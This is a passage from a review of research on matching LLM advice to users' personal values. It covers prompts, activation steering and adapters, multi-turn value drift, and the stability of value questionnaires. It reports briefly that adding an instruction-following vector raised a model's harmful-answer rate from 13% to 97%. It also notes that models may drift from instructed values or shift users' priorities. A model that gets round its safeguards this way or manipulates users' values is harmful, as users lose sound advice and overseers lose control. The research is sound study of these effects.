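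The Michigan vectors also come from differences in activations, and the models were instruction-trained, so the assumption probably holds only weakly. It's even less certain for the adapters. Abootorabi and colleagues found no reliable relation to the circle when they trained vectors directly to make preferred answers more likely. Adapters learn in a similar way, though the researchers didn't test them.

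Two targets can also conflict. In prompting tests, *VALUEFLOW* found that models roughly followed instructions to express two similar values, but tended to favour one when the values were opposed. A user who ranks both stimulation and security highly may therefore get advice that serves only one of them.

### How closely the answers matched

Another judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each answer expressed every value, from 1 to 6. The researchers compared the order of these ratings with the order of the person's scores, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

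ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of relevant values and d is the difference between a value's rank in the profile and its rank in the answer. A score of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

Ruth ranks the four values in the order security, caring, stimulation, resources. Suppose the judge rates advice to stay at 6 for security, 4 for caring, 3 for resources and 2 for stimulation. This order differs from Ruth's only in that the last two values are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For advice to join that expresses stimulation most, then resources, caring and security, ρ is −0.8.

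The table shows the average correlation for each method. It also shows the average score from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o gave the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the logic of its answers.

| Method | Llama, match | Llama, logic | Qwen3 8B, match | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 3.995 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.953 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
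| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.637 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.811 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | not tested |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.699 | 0.249 | not tested |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.478 | 3.163 | 0.543 | not tested |
| Adapters and selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | not tested |

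Telling the models a person's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost no difference on any of the three. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the demographic prompt only asked the models to tailor their framing and practical advice to the person, whereas the value prompts told them to make their recommendation consistent with the person's values. Still, a service that had only Ruth's demographic details would probably give her much the same advice as everyone else.

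Prompts with selected values did better than the full profile on all three models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that picking out the relevant values matters more than giving the model more information. When they removed the list of lower-priority values from the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as with the full profile. (This test used half as many answers, which is presumably why the first figure isn't 0.372.) So naming only the top two values did no better than supplying all nineteen, and the advantage came from also telling the model which relevant values to rank lower. The correlation may overstate how useful that list is, because it depends on getting the whole order right, and a user may care mostly about the top.

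On Llama, adding activation steering or adapters to the prompt improved the match considerably. The researchers also measured how much the value each answer expressed most strongly overlapped with the person's top relevant value, counting ties. The overlap averaged 0.41 out of 1 with the best method and 0.22 without personalisation. Ties lower the average, because an answer that expresses three values equally strongly can't overlap fully with a single top value.

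Qwen gained much less from changes to its internals. The prompt alone achieved a match of 0.541, activation steering added almost nothing, and adapters raised the match to 0.593. The researchers suggest that Qwen may follow instructions better. If so, developers of stronger models may get most of the benefit from a well-written prompt, without training nineteen adapters.

Closer matches generally came with weaker reasoning. Llama's logic score fell from 3.995 without personalisation to 3.41 with adapters and the prompt. Qwen's fell to 2.74 with activation steering and the prompt, below the score of 3 defined as adequate in the scoring guide, although the researchers had tuned the steering less carefully for Qwen than for Llama. For example, one of Llama's steered answers to the residency dilemma recommended taking the residency but also warned that staying with it might mean missing the chance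 to create something impactful, which was the reason for going.

### Users who prize power, achievement or their own safety

Some users got a much closer match than others. The table shows Llama's results for selected groups, according to the value they ranked first.

| User's top value | No personalisation | Selected values in the prompt | Adapters and prompt | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
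| Dominance over people | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Power through resources | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Personal security | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Stimulation | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Caring | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Protection of nature | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Each row is an average over only eight people, so small differences between rows mean little. But Qwen and Gemini also matched people with socially focused values better than people with personally focused ones. With selected values in the prompt, Gemini averaged 0.375 for the socially focused group and 0.330 for the personally focused group.

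Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe the self-enhancement values, power and achievement, as the hardest to steer towards. They suspect this is because models are prosocial and cautious by default, so values in line with those tendencies are easier to express. The default does seem to be the problem, since steering improved the match for self-enhancement values at least as much as for any others. Adapters and the prompt raised the match by an average of 0.43 across achievement, dominance and resources, compared with 0.36 across the five self-transcendence values. Users who prize power still ended up with a worse match because they started so far behind.

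*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a similar pattern. Prompts written to bring out a particular value raised the score for expressing achievement from 0.57 to 0.93 and the score for power from 0.64 to 0.87. Universalism also reached 0.93, but it rose less, from 0.81, because answers to the ordinary prompt already expressed it strongly.

The default may not come entirely from training on human feedback. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* finds that reward models differ in how much they favour agency (roughly, pursuing one's own goals) over communion (connection with other people). The base models they were built on already differed in this way, and the difference persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. If chatbots inherit values in the same way, a developer who wants to serve ambitious users equally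 well may have to start from a different base model.

Personal security doesn't fit the authors' explanation very well. A cautious model should suit people who put their own safety first, but its match with them was only 0.04 without personalisation and 0.42 with the best method. Perhaps the model's caution is mostly about harm to others. Ruth belongs to one of the groups that the system served worst, while someone like Daniel would get one of the better matches if he puts novelty first.

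The size of the gap probably also depends on the model. *VALUEFLOW* prompted ten models to express or reject 32 values, rights and duties. Claude 4 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4 changed least, and their answers stayed close to the default when the prompt asked them to reject benevolence or universalism. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a lot in both directions. When the prompt described someone who strongly rejects the well-being of the people closest to them, Claude refused to answer as that person. Most people would approve of that refusal, but the same resistance could make a model less likely to accept that a user reasonably puts her career ahead of a favour for a neighbour.

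### How far to trust the judge models

OpenAI's models wrote the dilemmas, checked them, rated the values in the answers and graded the logic. The researchers also trained the adapters on advice written by GPT-4o. The adapters may therefore have learned to express achievement in a way that GPT models recognise, which would exaggerate the best method's lead. An easy way to check would be to rate the same answers with another company's model.

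Numerical ratings of values are also unstable. *VALUEFLOW* had several models rate the same texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it). For 48% of the texts, some models gave a positive score and others a negative one, and rewording the prompt changed a rating by 3.6 points on average. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced these figures to 29% and 2.3 points. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same judge and prompt for every method, so a consistent bias would partly cancel out in their comparison. A figure such as 0.522 might still change considerably with a different judge.

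The researchers checked both judges against people. In the first check, 52 participants graded the logic of 299 answers. They ranked the three methods they saw in the same order as GPT-4o did, but gave the best-matching one, the adapters with the prompt, a noticeably higher score (3.88, against 3.41 from GPT-4o). The answers without personalisation scored 4.10 with people and 3.97 with GPT-4o.

Personalisation may damage an answer's reasoning less than GPT-4o's scores imply. GPT-4o gave lower marks to advice built on personally focused values even when only the prompt had changed, so the researchers think it marks answers down partly for the values they express. That is plausible, but the advice may also have been less well argued.

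Agreement on individual answers was poor. The researchers measured it with a version of Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.21 between the GPT-4o judge and a person, and 0.10 between two people. The researchers present this as a good result because the judge agreed with people about twice as well as people agreed with each other. But both figures are low, so the logic scores are useful only as averages over many answers.

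In the second check, 51 participants rated how strongly answers expressed particular values. The model wrote half of the answers without personalisation and half using the prompt with selected values.

| Values rated | No personalisation | Selected values in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 |

Ratings of the target values rose by 0.19 points on the six-point scale, while those of the others barely changed. The prompt therefore worked as intended, but the effect was small enough that readers might easily overlook it. The targets were already 0.45 points ahead of the other relevant values when the model knew nothing about the user, so the prompt only widened an existing gap. If the prompt had no effect, there would be about a 3% chance of a rise this large, which is decent but not overwhelming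 evidence of an effect.

The judge's value ratings correlated with people's at 0.48. People often disagree about which values a text expresses, so a much higher correlation may not be realistic, but better definitions might help. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a judge for Schwartz's ten values that reached a kappa of about 0.6 after its developers repeatedly revised its definitions to fit human annotations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because ten values are easier to tell apart than nineteen.

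The researchers tested the prompt in this second check because it was the weakest of their three targeted methods and its answers had none of the style changes that extra training can cause. They argue that the judge should agree with people at least as well on the stronger methods. That may be right, but nobody has checked whether human readers notice the much larger improvement that the judge found with adapters.

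### A matching answer can still be bad advice

Participants in the second check had to ignore whether they agreed with the advice and whether the value mattered to them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask people if the answers suited them, because a well-written answer might seem to reflect someone's values when it was only pleasant to read. This makes the measurement cleaner but doesn't show whether anyone got better advice. The test also covers only one answer, so it can't show whether the match would last through a conversation.

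The dilemmas make the task easier than it is in real life. Each one sets out two balanced options and includes the relevant facts, while real users often leave out the most important fact or ask about something that has an obviously better option. A developer could also test the Michigan system on real questions like those in *Growth First, Care Second?*, which examines how models trade off values in dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums.

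All three models were also small or inexpensive, and far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model might find the relevant values in a full profile without help, which would make the selection formula unnecessary. There is no sign of this so far, as the gap between using selected values and using the full profile was 0.08 on Llama and 0.14 on both Qwen and Gemini.

The system also treats a person's questionnaire scores as their true values. If Ruth's score for personal security is too high because she filled in the PVQ in the week her car broke down, matching the advice more closely to her scores would make it worse.

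Even with an accurate profile, the match depends on which values an answer expresses, not on what would happen if Ruth followed it. Suppose her employer is close to bankruptcy and she doesn't know. An answer that calls her job safe and tells her to keep it would still get a high rating for security. GPT-4o would also rate the answer's logic as sound, because it checks the reasoning only against what she wrote. A good adviser who knew how much she cares about security would first ask how the company is doing.

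## Whose values win over a conversation: the Delft experiment

The Michigan study scored one answer to each dilemma, but Ruth would probably write back. She might bring up her rent, object to a point or become more interested in the start-up, and the model would base each reply on the whole conversation so far. Its advice may fit her values in the first reply but no longer fit them by the tenth.

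In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology tested whether the model's or the user's values win over a conversation. They steered an assistant towards one value while a simulated user pushed for the same value or the opposite one, and tracked which value the conversation expressed over ten turns.

### The set-up

Three open models played the assistant: Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. A fourth, Google's Gemma 4 31B, played the user. The researchers wrote ten scenarios, five that set self-direction against security and five that set universalism against power. In one scenario, which is close to Ruth's question, the user has a stable job and could take up more independent work with a less predictable income. In one of the power scenarios, the user must decide whether to share information that gives their team an advantage.

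Each scenario ran under seven conditions. In three of them the assistant had no target value, and the user pushed for neither value, for the first or for the second. In the other four both sides had a target, either the same one or opposite ones. The researchers steered the assistant in four ways:

- **Prompt:** an instruction tells the assistant to emphasise the target value.
- **Adaptive prompt:** a judge model rates each reply from −2 to 2 and inserts a reminder if the reply has drifted towards the opposite value, with firmer wording for strong drift.
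- **Activation steering:** the program adds a vector to the model's activations, as in the Michigan study. Here the vector is the average activation for texts about one value minus the average for texts about its opposite, so it pushes towards security and away from self-direction at once.
- **Adaptive activation steering:** the strength of the push depends on where the activations already point.

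The last method replaces the fixed strength α with

α′ = α · σ(−h · v)

where h is the activations, v is the steering vector and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the activations already point towards the target value, the strength falls towards 0. If they point the other way, it rises towards α.

The researchers tested 19 set-ups, made up of three conditions without assistant steering and four conditions with four methods each. Across three models and ten scenarios, this gave 570 configurations, and they ran each one five times.

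### Reading values from activations

Liscio and colleagues measured values with a linear probe, a simple formula that converts a model's activations into scores:

s = Wh + b

Here s is a list of ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's original values. The researchers fitted W and b on about 54,000 texts that already had value labels, and used about 13,000 others to choose the best version of the probe and measure its accuracy. After each turn they ran the conversation through the model again without steering, so the steering vector couldn't raise the score directly. They put the scores on a common scale and took the difference between the two competing values:

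A = score for self-direction − score for security

In the other five scenarios, A is universalism minus power. The **average effect** is the mean of A over the ten turns, and the **net drift** is A in the last turn minus A in the first.

The probe is only moderately accurate. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, it scores the one that expresses the value higher 82% to 84% of the time. The rank correlation between its scores and the labels was about 0.75 for security but only 0.24 to 0.30 for power, so the results on power are less reliable. The researchers trained it on separate texts, not conversations, and didn't check its readings against people's judgements. Because A is a difference, it can't show whether one value rose or the other fell.

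### The default side usually prevailed

Without steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. The preference for self-direction may help explain an odd result from the Michigan study, where unpersonalised advice hardly matched the priorities of people who put personal security first.

When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. A user who pushed for power moved the average across zero to the power side, but one who pushed for security only weakened the preference for self-direction. Steering the assistant the same way as the user added little for Qwen and Llama 8B, though prompts had some extra effect on Llama 70B.

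In 48 cases, the researchers steered the assistant towards one value while the user wanted the other (three models, two trade-offs, four methods, and two ways of assigning the values). The average effect favoured the model's default value in 39 of them, and it didn't matter much whether the assistant or the user was pushing for it. For example, when the assistant was steered towards security and the user wanted independence, independence usually prevailed, as it did when the roles were reversed.

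Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias decides the outcome. The count probably overstates the bias's influence, because it records a win for the default side whenever the average stays above zero, and the averages started above zero. A push towards security could halve the preference for self-direction and still be counted as a loss. The probe's training texts determine where zero falls, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a reply treats both values equally. The 48 cases also come from only six combinations of model and trade-off.

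Other evidence suggests that defaults explain only part of how models respond to pressure. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave five families of models forced choices between two options, with and without a short cue favouring one or the other. The strength of a model's initial preference accounted for at most 17% of the variation in how unequally it responded to the two opposite cues. Models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from them on everyday dilemmas, the test closest to Ruth's situation, but easier to push further in the same direction on choices about whose life to save.

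The two studies are compatible. Blandfort and colleagues measured how far a cue moves a model, while the Delft count records which side the model ends up on. A model with a strong preference can move a long way without changing sides.

Some cues even backfired. In the life-and-death choices, 18% of the significant effects went against the cue, compared with 0.2% in the everyday dilemmas.

### A strong start that fades

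An average can hide large changes within a conversation. In one condition, a prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen scored 2.10 in the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 in every later turn. If all nine later scores had been 0.3, the ten-turn average would be 0.48, and the first reply would account for almost half of it. Testing only the first reply would greatly overestimate the prompt's effect over the whole conversation. Llama 70B's score fell more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama 8B's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

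The user's pressure explains only part of Qwen's fall. Its net drift was −1.96 in this condition, −1.39 when the user also pushed for self-direction, and −0.87 when neither side pushed for any value. Qwen seems to express self-direction unusually strongly in reply to the opening question, whatever comes next.

The evidence of a return to the default is clearer in conversations where both the prompt and the user pushed against it. When both pushed Llama 8B towards power, its replies moved that way for three or four turns, then moved back, and by the seventh turn they were on the universalism side.

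The table shows what happened when both sides pushed for security. Positive drift is movement back towards self-direction. Coherence is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how fluent and relevant the replies were.

| Steering of the assistant | Qwen: drift | Qwen: coherence | Llama 8B: drift | Llama 8B: coherence | Llama 70B: drift | Llama 70B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (user only) | −1.18 | 80 | 0.09 | 93 | 0.03 | 93 |
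| Prompt | −0.09 | 79 | 1.25 | 93 | 0.89 | 93 |
| Adaptive prompt | −0.39 | 81 | 1.04 | 93 | 0.92 | 93 |
| Activation steering | −0.06 | 25 | −0.48 | 29 | −0.14 | 79 |
| Adaptive activation steering | −0.86 | 46 | −0.37 | 74 | −0.14 | 84 |

With prompts, both Llama models moved a long way back towards self-direction, even though the user and the instruction both favoured security. Qwen didn't revert under any method.

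Alternatively, the simulated user may have stopped pushing. Gemma, which played the user, was also following a prompt, and its instructions may have lost their influence in the same way. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that models talking to each other settle into whatever behaviour training reinforced most. The Delft data give some evidence against the idea that Gemma stopped pushing. When only the user pushed for security, both Llama models finished closer to security than when nobody pushed, so Gemma must still have had some effect.

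### Prompts drift, activation steering breaks down

Prompted replies stayed as fluent as unsteered ones in every condition, so a reader would have no obvious sign that the value had faded. Replies produced with activation steering drifted back less, but the steering sometimes ruined the text. In one conversation about the job, steering towards security made Llama 70B repeat "lack of" endlessly in its fifth reply. For Qwen, the share of sentences that closely resembled an earlier one rose from 9% without steering to 74% when both sides pushed for security. The measure of resemblance comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

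Some of activation steering's apparent stability comes from this collapse, because a model that repeats itself gets nearly the same probe score every turn. Llama 70B is a fairer test because its text stayed mostly readable. It drifted little, but its average effect was −0.03, so the steering had brought it to about neutral rather than to a clear preference for security.

Increasing the steering strength didn't help. With activation steering towards security, Llama 8B's coherence fell from 90 at a strength of 3 to 29 at 4 and 12 at 5, while the average effect barely changed between 4 and 5.

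All three models broke down when steered towards security. The two Llama models also broke down when steered towards universalism, which they already favoured, so steering against a model's default values can't fully explain the collapse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) similarly finds that reversing a steering vector can turn a small gain on a knowledge test into a loss. Developers therefore have to test each direction separately.

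Activation steering also reduces quality when it targets behaviours other than values. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence of 49 with activation steering and about 88 with prompts across many kinds of behaviour. Better methods may reduce this loss. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) sets the steering strength separately for each token (a word or part of a word), which worked better than existing activation methods, especially among answers that stayed coherent. Prompts were still better for complex instructions.

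Reminders cut Llama 8B's drift from 1.15 to 0.18 when both sides pushed for power, but they hardly helped with security. In an experiment from *Drift No More?* (2025), a single reminder immediately brought a model back to its instructions, but those instructions were rules such as a word limit. It is much easier to tell whether a reply is under 100 words than whether it gives security enough weight.

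### Default values and prompted values

A prompt's effect may fade because prompting doesn't change values the way training does. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two inside several models. They collected replies to 26,334 real user questions, with and without an instruction to prioritise a value, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies by whether they expressed that value. From these they computed two steering vectors for each value, one for how the model expresses it by default and one for how the model expresses it when instructed.

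The researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B with each type of vector and had it fill in the PVQ. The default vectors raised the score for the target value by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale, and the prompted vectors raised it by 2.44. When the researchers removed from each vector the part that overlapped with the other, the effect fell to 0.23 points for the default vectors and 1.31 for the prompted ones.

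The prompted vectors therefore contain something extra, much of which was the same for all ten values. Han and colleagues think it represents following instructions in general. When they added it to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 97% of the time on one benchmark, up from 13%.

So an instruction to prioritise security probably works partly by making the model more obedient. If so, the effect would weaken if the instruction lost influence as the conversation grew. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds and eventually returned to their default behaviour. One proposed cause is that the instruction makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes. This fits the Delft results, but nobody has yet tracked Han's two kinds of vector through a conversation.

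Values set by a prompt can fade even when nobody argues against them. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues instructed two models to respond as a person who strongly values or strongly rejects benevolence, then asked them 100 unrelated questions in a row. The answers drifted towards neutral under both instructions, slightly faster under the instruction to reject benevolence.

The method behind this result varies the strength of steering by describing a person in the prompt who "strongly values", "slightly values", "slightly rejects" or "strongly rejects" something. A judge model then ranks the answer among five texts whose intensity is already known, and repeats this with other texts. The answer's score is the one that best fits these rankings under a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that covers six texts instead of two. Subtracting the unsteered answer's score from this score gives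 the effect of steering.

Across ten models, some values moved much more than others. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, while hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Security mostly moved down, because the default answers already expressed it strongly. That strong default is compatible with the Delft finding, since a model can express security strongly and still favour self-direction when the two conflict.

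When a prompt listed five values at different strengths, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the answer, and the values marked as rejected mostly became weaker instead of turning negative. For Ruth, a prompt with one strong priority would probably work better than one reproducing the exact proportions of her profile.

### Users whose priorities run against the default

These results should worry users like Ruth. With her profile in the prompt, the model's first reply might be cautious, but later replies could gradually give more weight to independence while sounding just as reasonable. Daniel would be less likely to notice a problem, because his liking for novelty is next to self-direction on Schwartz's circle.

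She could counter some of the drift by restating her priorities, since the assistants tended to follow a user who pushed consistently. But people often ask for advice because they are undecided. In one unsteered Delft conversation about the job, the user gave both sides equal weight. Llama 70B's first reply was balanced, but by the seventh turn it was writing, "it sounds like you're genuinely feeling unfulfilled". The preference for self-direction disappeared only when the user brought up money again.

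Conversations like Ruth's may be especially prone to drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models moved from their usual assistant character and found the most movement in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and little in coding. Newer models can drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, though restating the instruction helped.

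A developer could also check each reply before the user sees it, whereas the adaptive prompt in the Delft experiment reacts only after a drifting reply has been sent. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compares two ways of making a model's advice match the values it lists as ones it should encourage. Rewriting the final reply worked better than correcting the reasoning behind it. Power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, so checking only the reasoning would miss this omission for ambitious users.

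Such a check needs the user's values to stay the same, and a real user's may not. Gemma had instructions to keep pushing for the same value, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) finds that talking to a language model can temporarily shift people's priorities towards personally focused values. If Ruth favours the start-up by the tenth turn, the transcript alone won't show whether she has worked out what she wants or the model has shifted her priorities.

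## How stable a value profile is over time and across situations

A developer could check whether a conversation has shifted Ruth's priorities by comparing what she writes now with the questionnaire she filled in at sign-up. That works only if her old answers still describe her. A service built on the Michigan design would depend on the same assumption in every reply, because it would use one short PVQ to advise her for months or years.

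"Stable" can mean four different things:

- **Rank-order stability** is the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is high if Ruth still values security more than Daniel does, whatever has happened to both their scores.
- **Mean-level stability** concerns a group's average. If everybody's score for stimulation falls by half a point, the average changes but nobody's place relative to other people does.
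- **Profile stability** concerns the order of values within one person. Researchers correlate Ruth's list of scores with her own later list, so each person gets a separate figure.
- **Stability across settings** means that Ruth would rank her values the same way for her work as for her family.

Ruth's decision depends on how she ranks her own goals for a job, so an adviser relies mainly on profile stability and stability across settings. Most published figures are rank-order correlations.

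### People who answered more than once

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the PVQ to 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, ran the first such study of the nineteen refined values, testing 465 students four times between the ages of 15 and 18.

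Two larger studies followed adults of all ages. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2,875 Australians who repeatedly picked the most and least important of five values. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) uses seven waves of a Dutch panel with 1,599 members. The table also includes earlier retest figures cited in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu).

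| People | Time between answers | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier retest study | 6 weeks | 0.75 |
| Earlier studies of life changes | 1 to 2 years | 0.56 |
| Australian adults | 2 years | 0.55 |
| Dutch adults | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 |
| Dutch adults | 12 years | 0.44 |
| Young adults | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |

The young adults' second four-year correlation is higher than the six-week figure, so differences in samples, questionnaires and statistical methods must matter a good deal. A developer who quotes only the 0.77 is choosing the most favourable figure available.

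Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years in a fifth study, *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, and called their priorities "highly stable". The exception was conservation values among women, which were most stable at age 50 and less stable after that. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe the same results as "moderate stability"; psychologists have no agreed cut-off for either term.

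Much of the apparent instability in the Dutch figures seems to come from the measurement. The correlation was 0.53 after one year and still 0.44 after twelve. If real changes in people's values had caused the first year's drop and had continued at that pace, the correlation would have been close to zero by the end. Passing moods, careless answers and short scales probably explain most of that first drop. If this noise is about equally large in every wave, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough estimate of 0.83 for the true stability of people's relative positions after the first year.

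This is encouraging for Schwartz's theory, but less so for a service that relies on one questionnaire. Ruth's values may well last, but a single set of answers measures them imprecisely.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed 10,860 members of the same Dutch panel and found that about half of the variation in scores was within people rather than between them. They interpret this as values changing within individuals. But individuals' steady upward or downward trends explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation. The rest of the within-person variation must be fluctuations or measurement error, and they measured hedonism with only one item.

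### Important values last longer, with exceptions

Lake and colleagues also estimated stability separately for people who gave a value more or less weight. For power through resources, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. Most values were likewise more stable among people who gave them more weight. The researchers suggest that people act more often on the values they care about, which strengthens those values.

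One of the estimates is exactly 1.00, which is very unlikely for an ordinary retest correlation from a noisy questionnaire. The general pattern is therefore more believable than the individual figures.

The pattern would help Daniel more than Ruth. The correlation for stimulation rose to 0.79 around the 80th percentile, while the correlation for personal security was only 0.58 there, not much above its 0.50 at the median. Benevolence and security were the main exceptions, perhaps because social norms push everyone to act on these values regardless of how much they personally care about them.

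### The order of values within one person

Among the young adults, three quarters had a profile correlation above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. The remaining quarter changed more, and a service could not know in advance which users would be in that group.

Leijen and colleagues found a similar spread over twelve years. The median profile correlation was 0.70, but a quarter of people were below 0.47. One person's was −0.97, an almost complete reversal, although misreading the scale could also produce that result. Among Millennials, the youngest generation in the panel, the median was only 0.51.

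Even these figures are inflated, because most people rank benevolence high and power low, so two strangers' profiles would also correlate. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average person's profile before comparing someone's earlier and later answers, which leaves only what is distinctive about that person. In the adolescent study, the average profile correlation was 0.66 before this correction and 0.45 after it.

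The lower number is the relevant one for personalised advice. A model can predict without a questionnaire that Ruth cares more about her family than about giving orders. The questionnaire is useful for showing how her values differ from other people's, and those differences are less stable.

### Ageing and life events

Average values change slowly. As the young adults in Vecchione's study grew older, they gave more weight to conservation, self-transcendence and power and less to achievement, while openness to change stayed level. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels covering 18 and 26 years and found that all four higher-order values kept changing until about age 40.

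Those changes can add up. According to Leijen's statistical model, the weight Dutch Millennials gave to stimulation fell by about 0.55 points over twelve years, while the weight they gave to security rose by about 0.36. Suppose Daniel, who is 34, had filled in a questionnaire at 22. If he had changed like the average Dutch Millennial, security would have gained about 0.9 points relative to stimulation, and advice from a language model using his old profile would favour the start-up too strongly.

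A broad score can also hide changes in its components. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a survey of 80,814 people in which older respondents gave more weight to respect than younger ones but less to behaving properly. Both belong to conformity, so the differences partly cancelled out. The survey compared people of different ages at one time, so some of these differences may be generational.

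Major events might make a profile out of date much faster. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies and found an average change of 0.33 standard deviations. The largest changes were in conservation values, at 0.94 after war or terrorism (only three samples) and 0.79 after regional economic upheaval (only two).

It is hard to say how much of this the events caused. The studies differed so widely that Pop and David doubt whether a single average is meaningful. Conservation values changed by 0.46 when researchers only let time pass, more than the 0.40 for all events combined. Pop and David also looked for change in general rather than in a particular direction, and report positive averages for both openness and conservation, which are opposites. If they pooled the size of each change and ignored its direction, random variation would look like an effect.

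Their tables include no result for the birth of a child, which could easily affect how Ruth feels about an unreliable salary. A sensible service would ask her again after such an event, but the evidence doesn't establish which events matter most.

### Are personality traits more stable?

In *Personality Stability and Change*, Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) pooled 189 samples with 178,503 people and found that the rank-order stability of traits rises through early life, then levels off at around age 25. Narrow traits, such as sociability, were less stable than broad ones, such as extraversion.

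Lake and colleagues measured narrow traits and values over the same two years. The average correlation was 0.75 for the fifteen traits and 0.55 for the twenty values, though some of this gap may reflect differences in how the two questionnaires worked. The gap disappeared around the 80th percentile, where the averages were 0.74 for traits and 0.77 for values. A three-year study, *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, found that acquaintances' reports of a person's values were as stable as their reports of that person's traits.

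Even if traits are somewhat more stable, they remain a less direct guide to Ruth's decision than her values.

### What a correlation of 0.7 means for one user

To advise Ruth, a model needs information about whether she still puts one value above another. A correlation describes a group, but a simple calculation links it to this question about her.

Take two values and let D be the difference between a person's scores for them. If D is positive, the person ranks the first value higher. Suppose D is normally distributed around zero and has a retest correlation of r. The chance that a randomly chosen person keeps the two values in the same order is then

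P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At r = 0.7, this is about 75%. Since tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time, a correlation that psychologists regard as high gets a developer halfway from guessing to certainty. At r = 0.55 the chance is 69%, and even at r = 0.9 it is only 86%.

The formula can be derived geometrically. With scores in standard units, the later difference equals r times the earlier one plus independent noise. On a plot with the earlier difference on one axis and the noise on the other, people form a round cloud, and the share of people in any slice depends only on the slice's angle. One line through the centre separates people by the order of their values at the first test, and another separates them by the order at the second. These lines meet at an angle of arccos(r). People whose values switch order lie in the two opposite slices with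 that angle, which together make up arccos(r)/π of the cloud.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. One is that r is the retest correlation of the difference between two values' scores, whereas the published figures are for single values. These correlations can differ for neighbouring values, because subtracting one score from the other removes any stable part they share. Suppose security and conformity each have a retest correlation of 0.7, and a stable part they share, such as general caution, makes up 40% of each score's variance. The correlation of the difference is then only 0.5, and the chance that the two values keep the same order falls to 67%.

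The 75% chance of two values keeping the same order at r = 0.7 also assumes that the average difference between them is zero, which isn't true of values that almost everyone ranks high or low. Most people put caring far above dominance over people, so few score the two closely enough for noise to reverse their order. The chance rises to 85% if the average gap is one standard deviation, and to 97% if it is two. But pairs with large gaps are the least informative, because nearly everyone has them in the same order.

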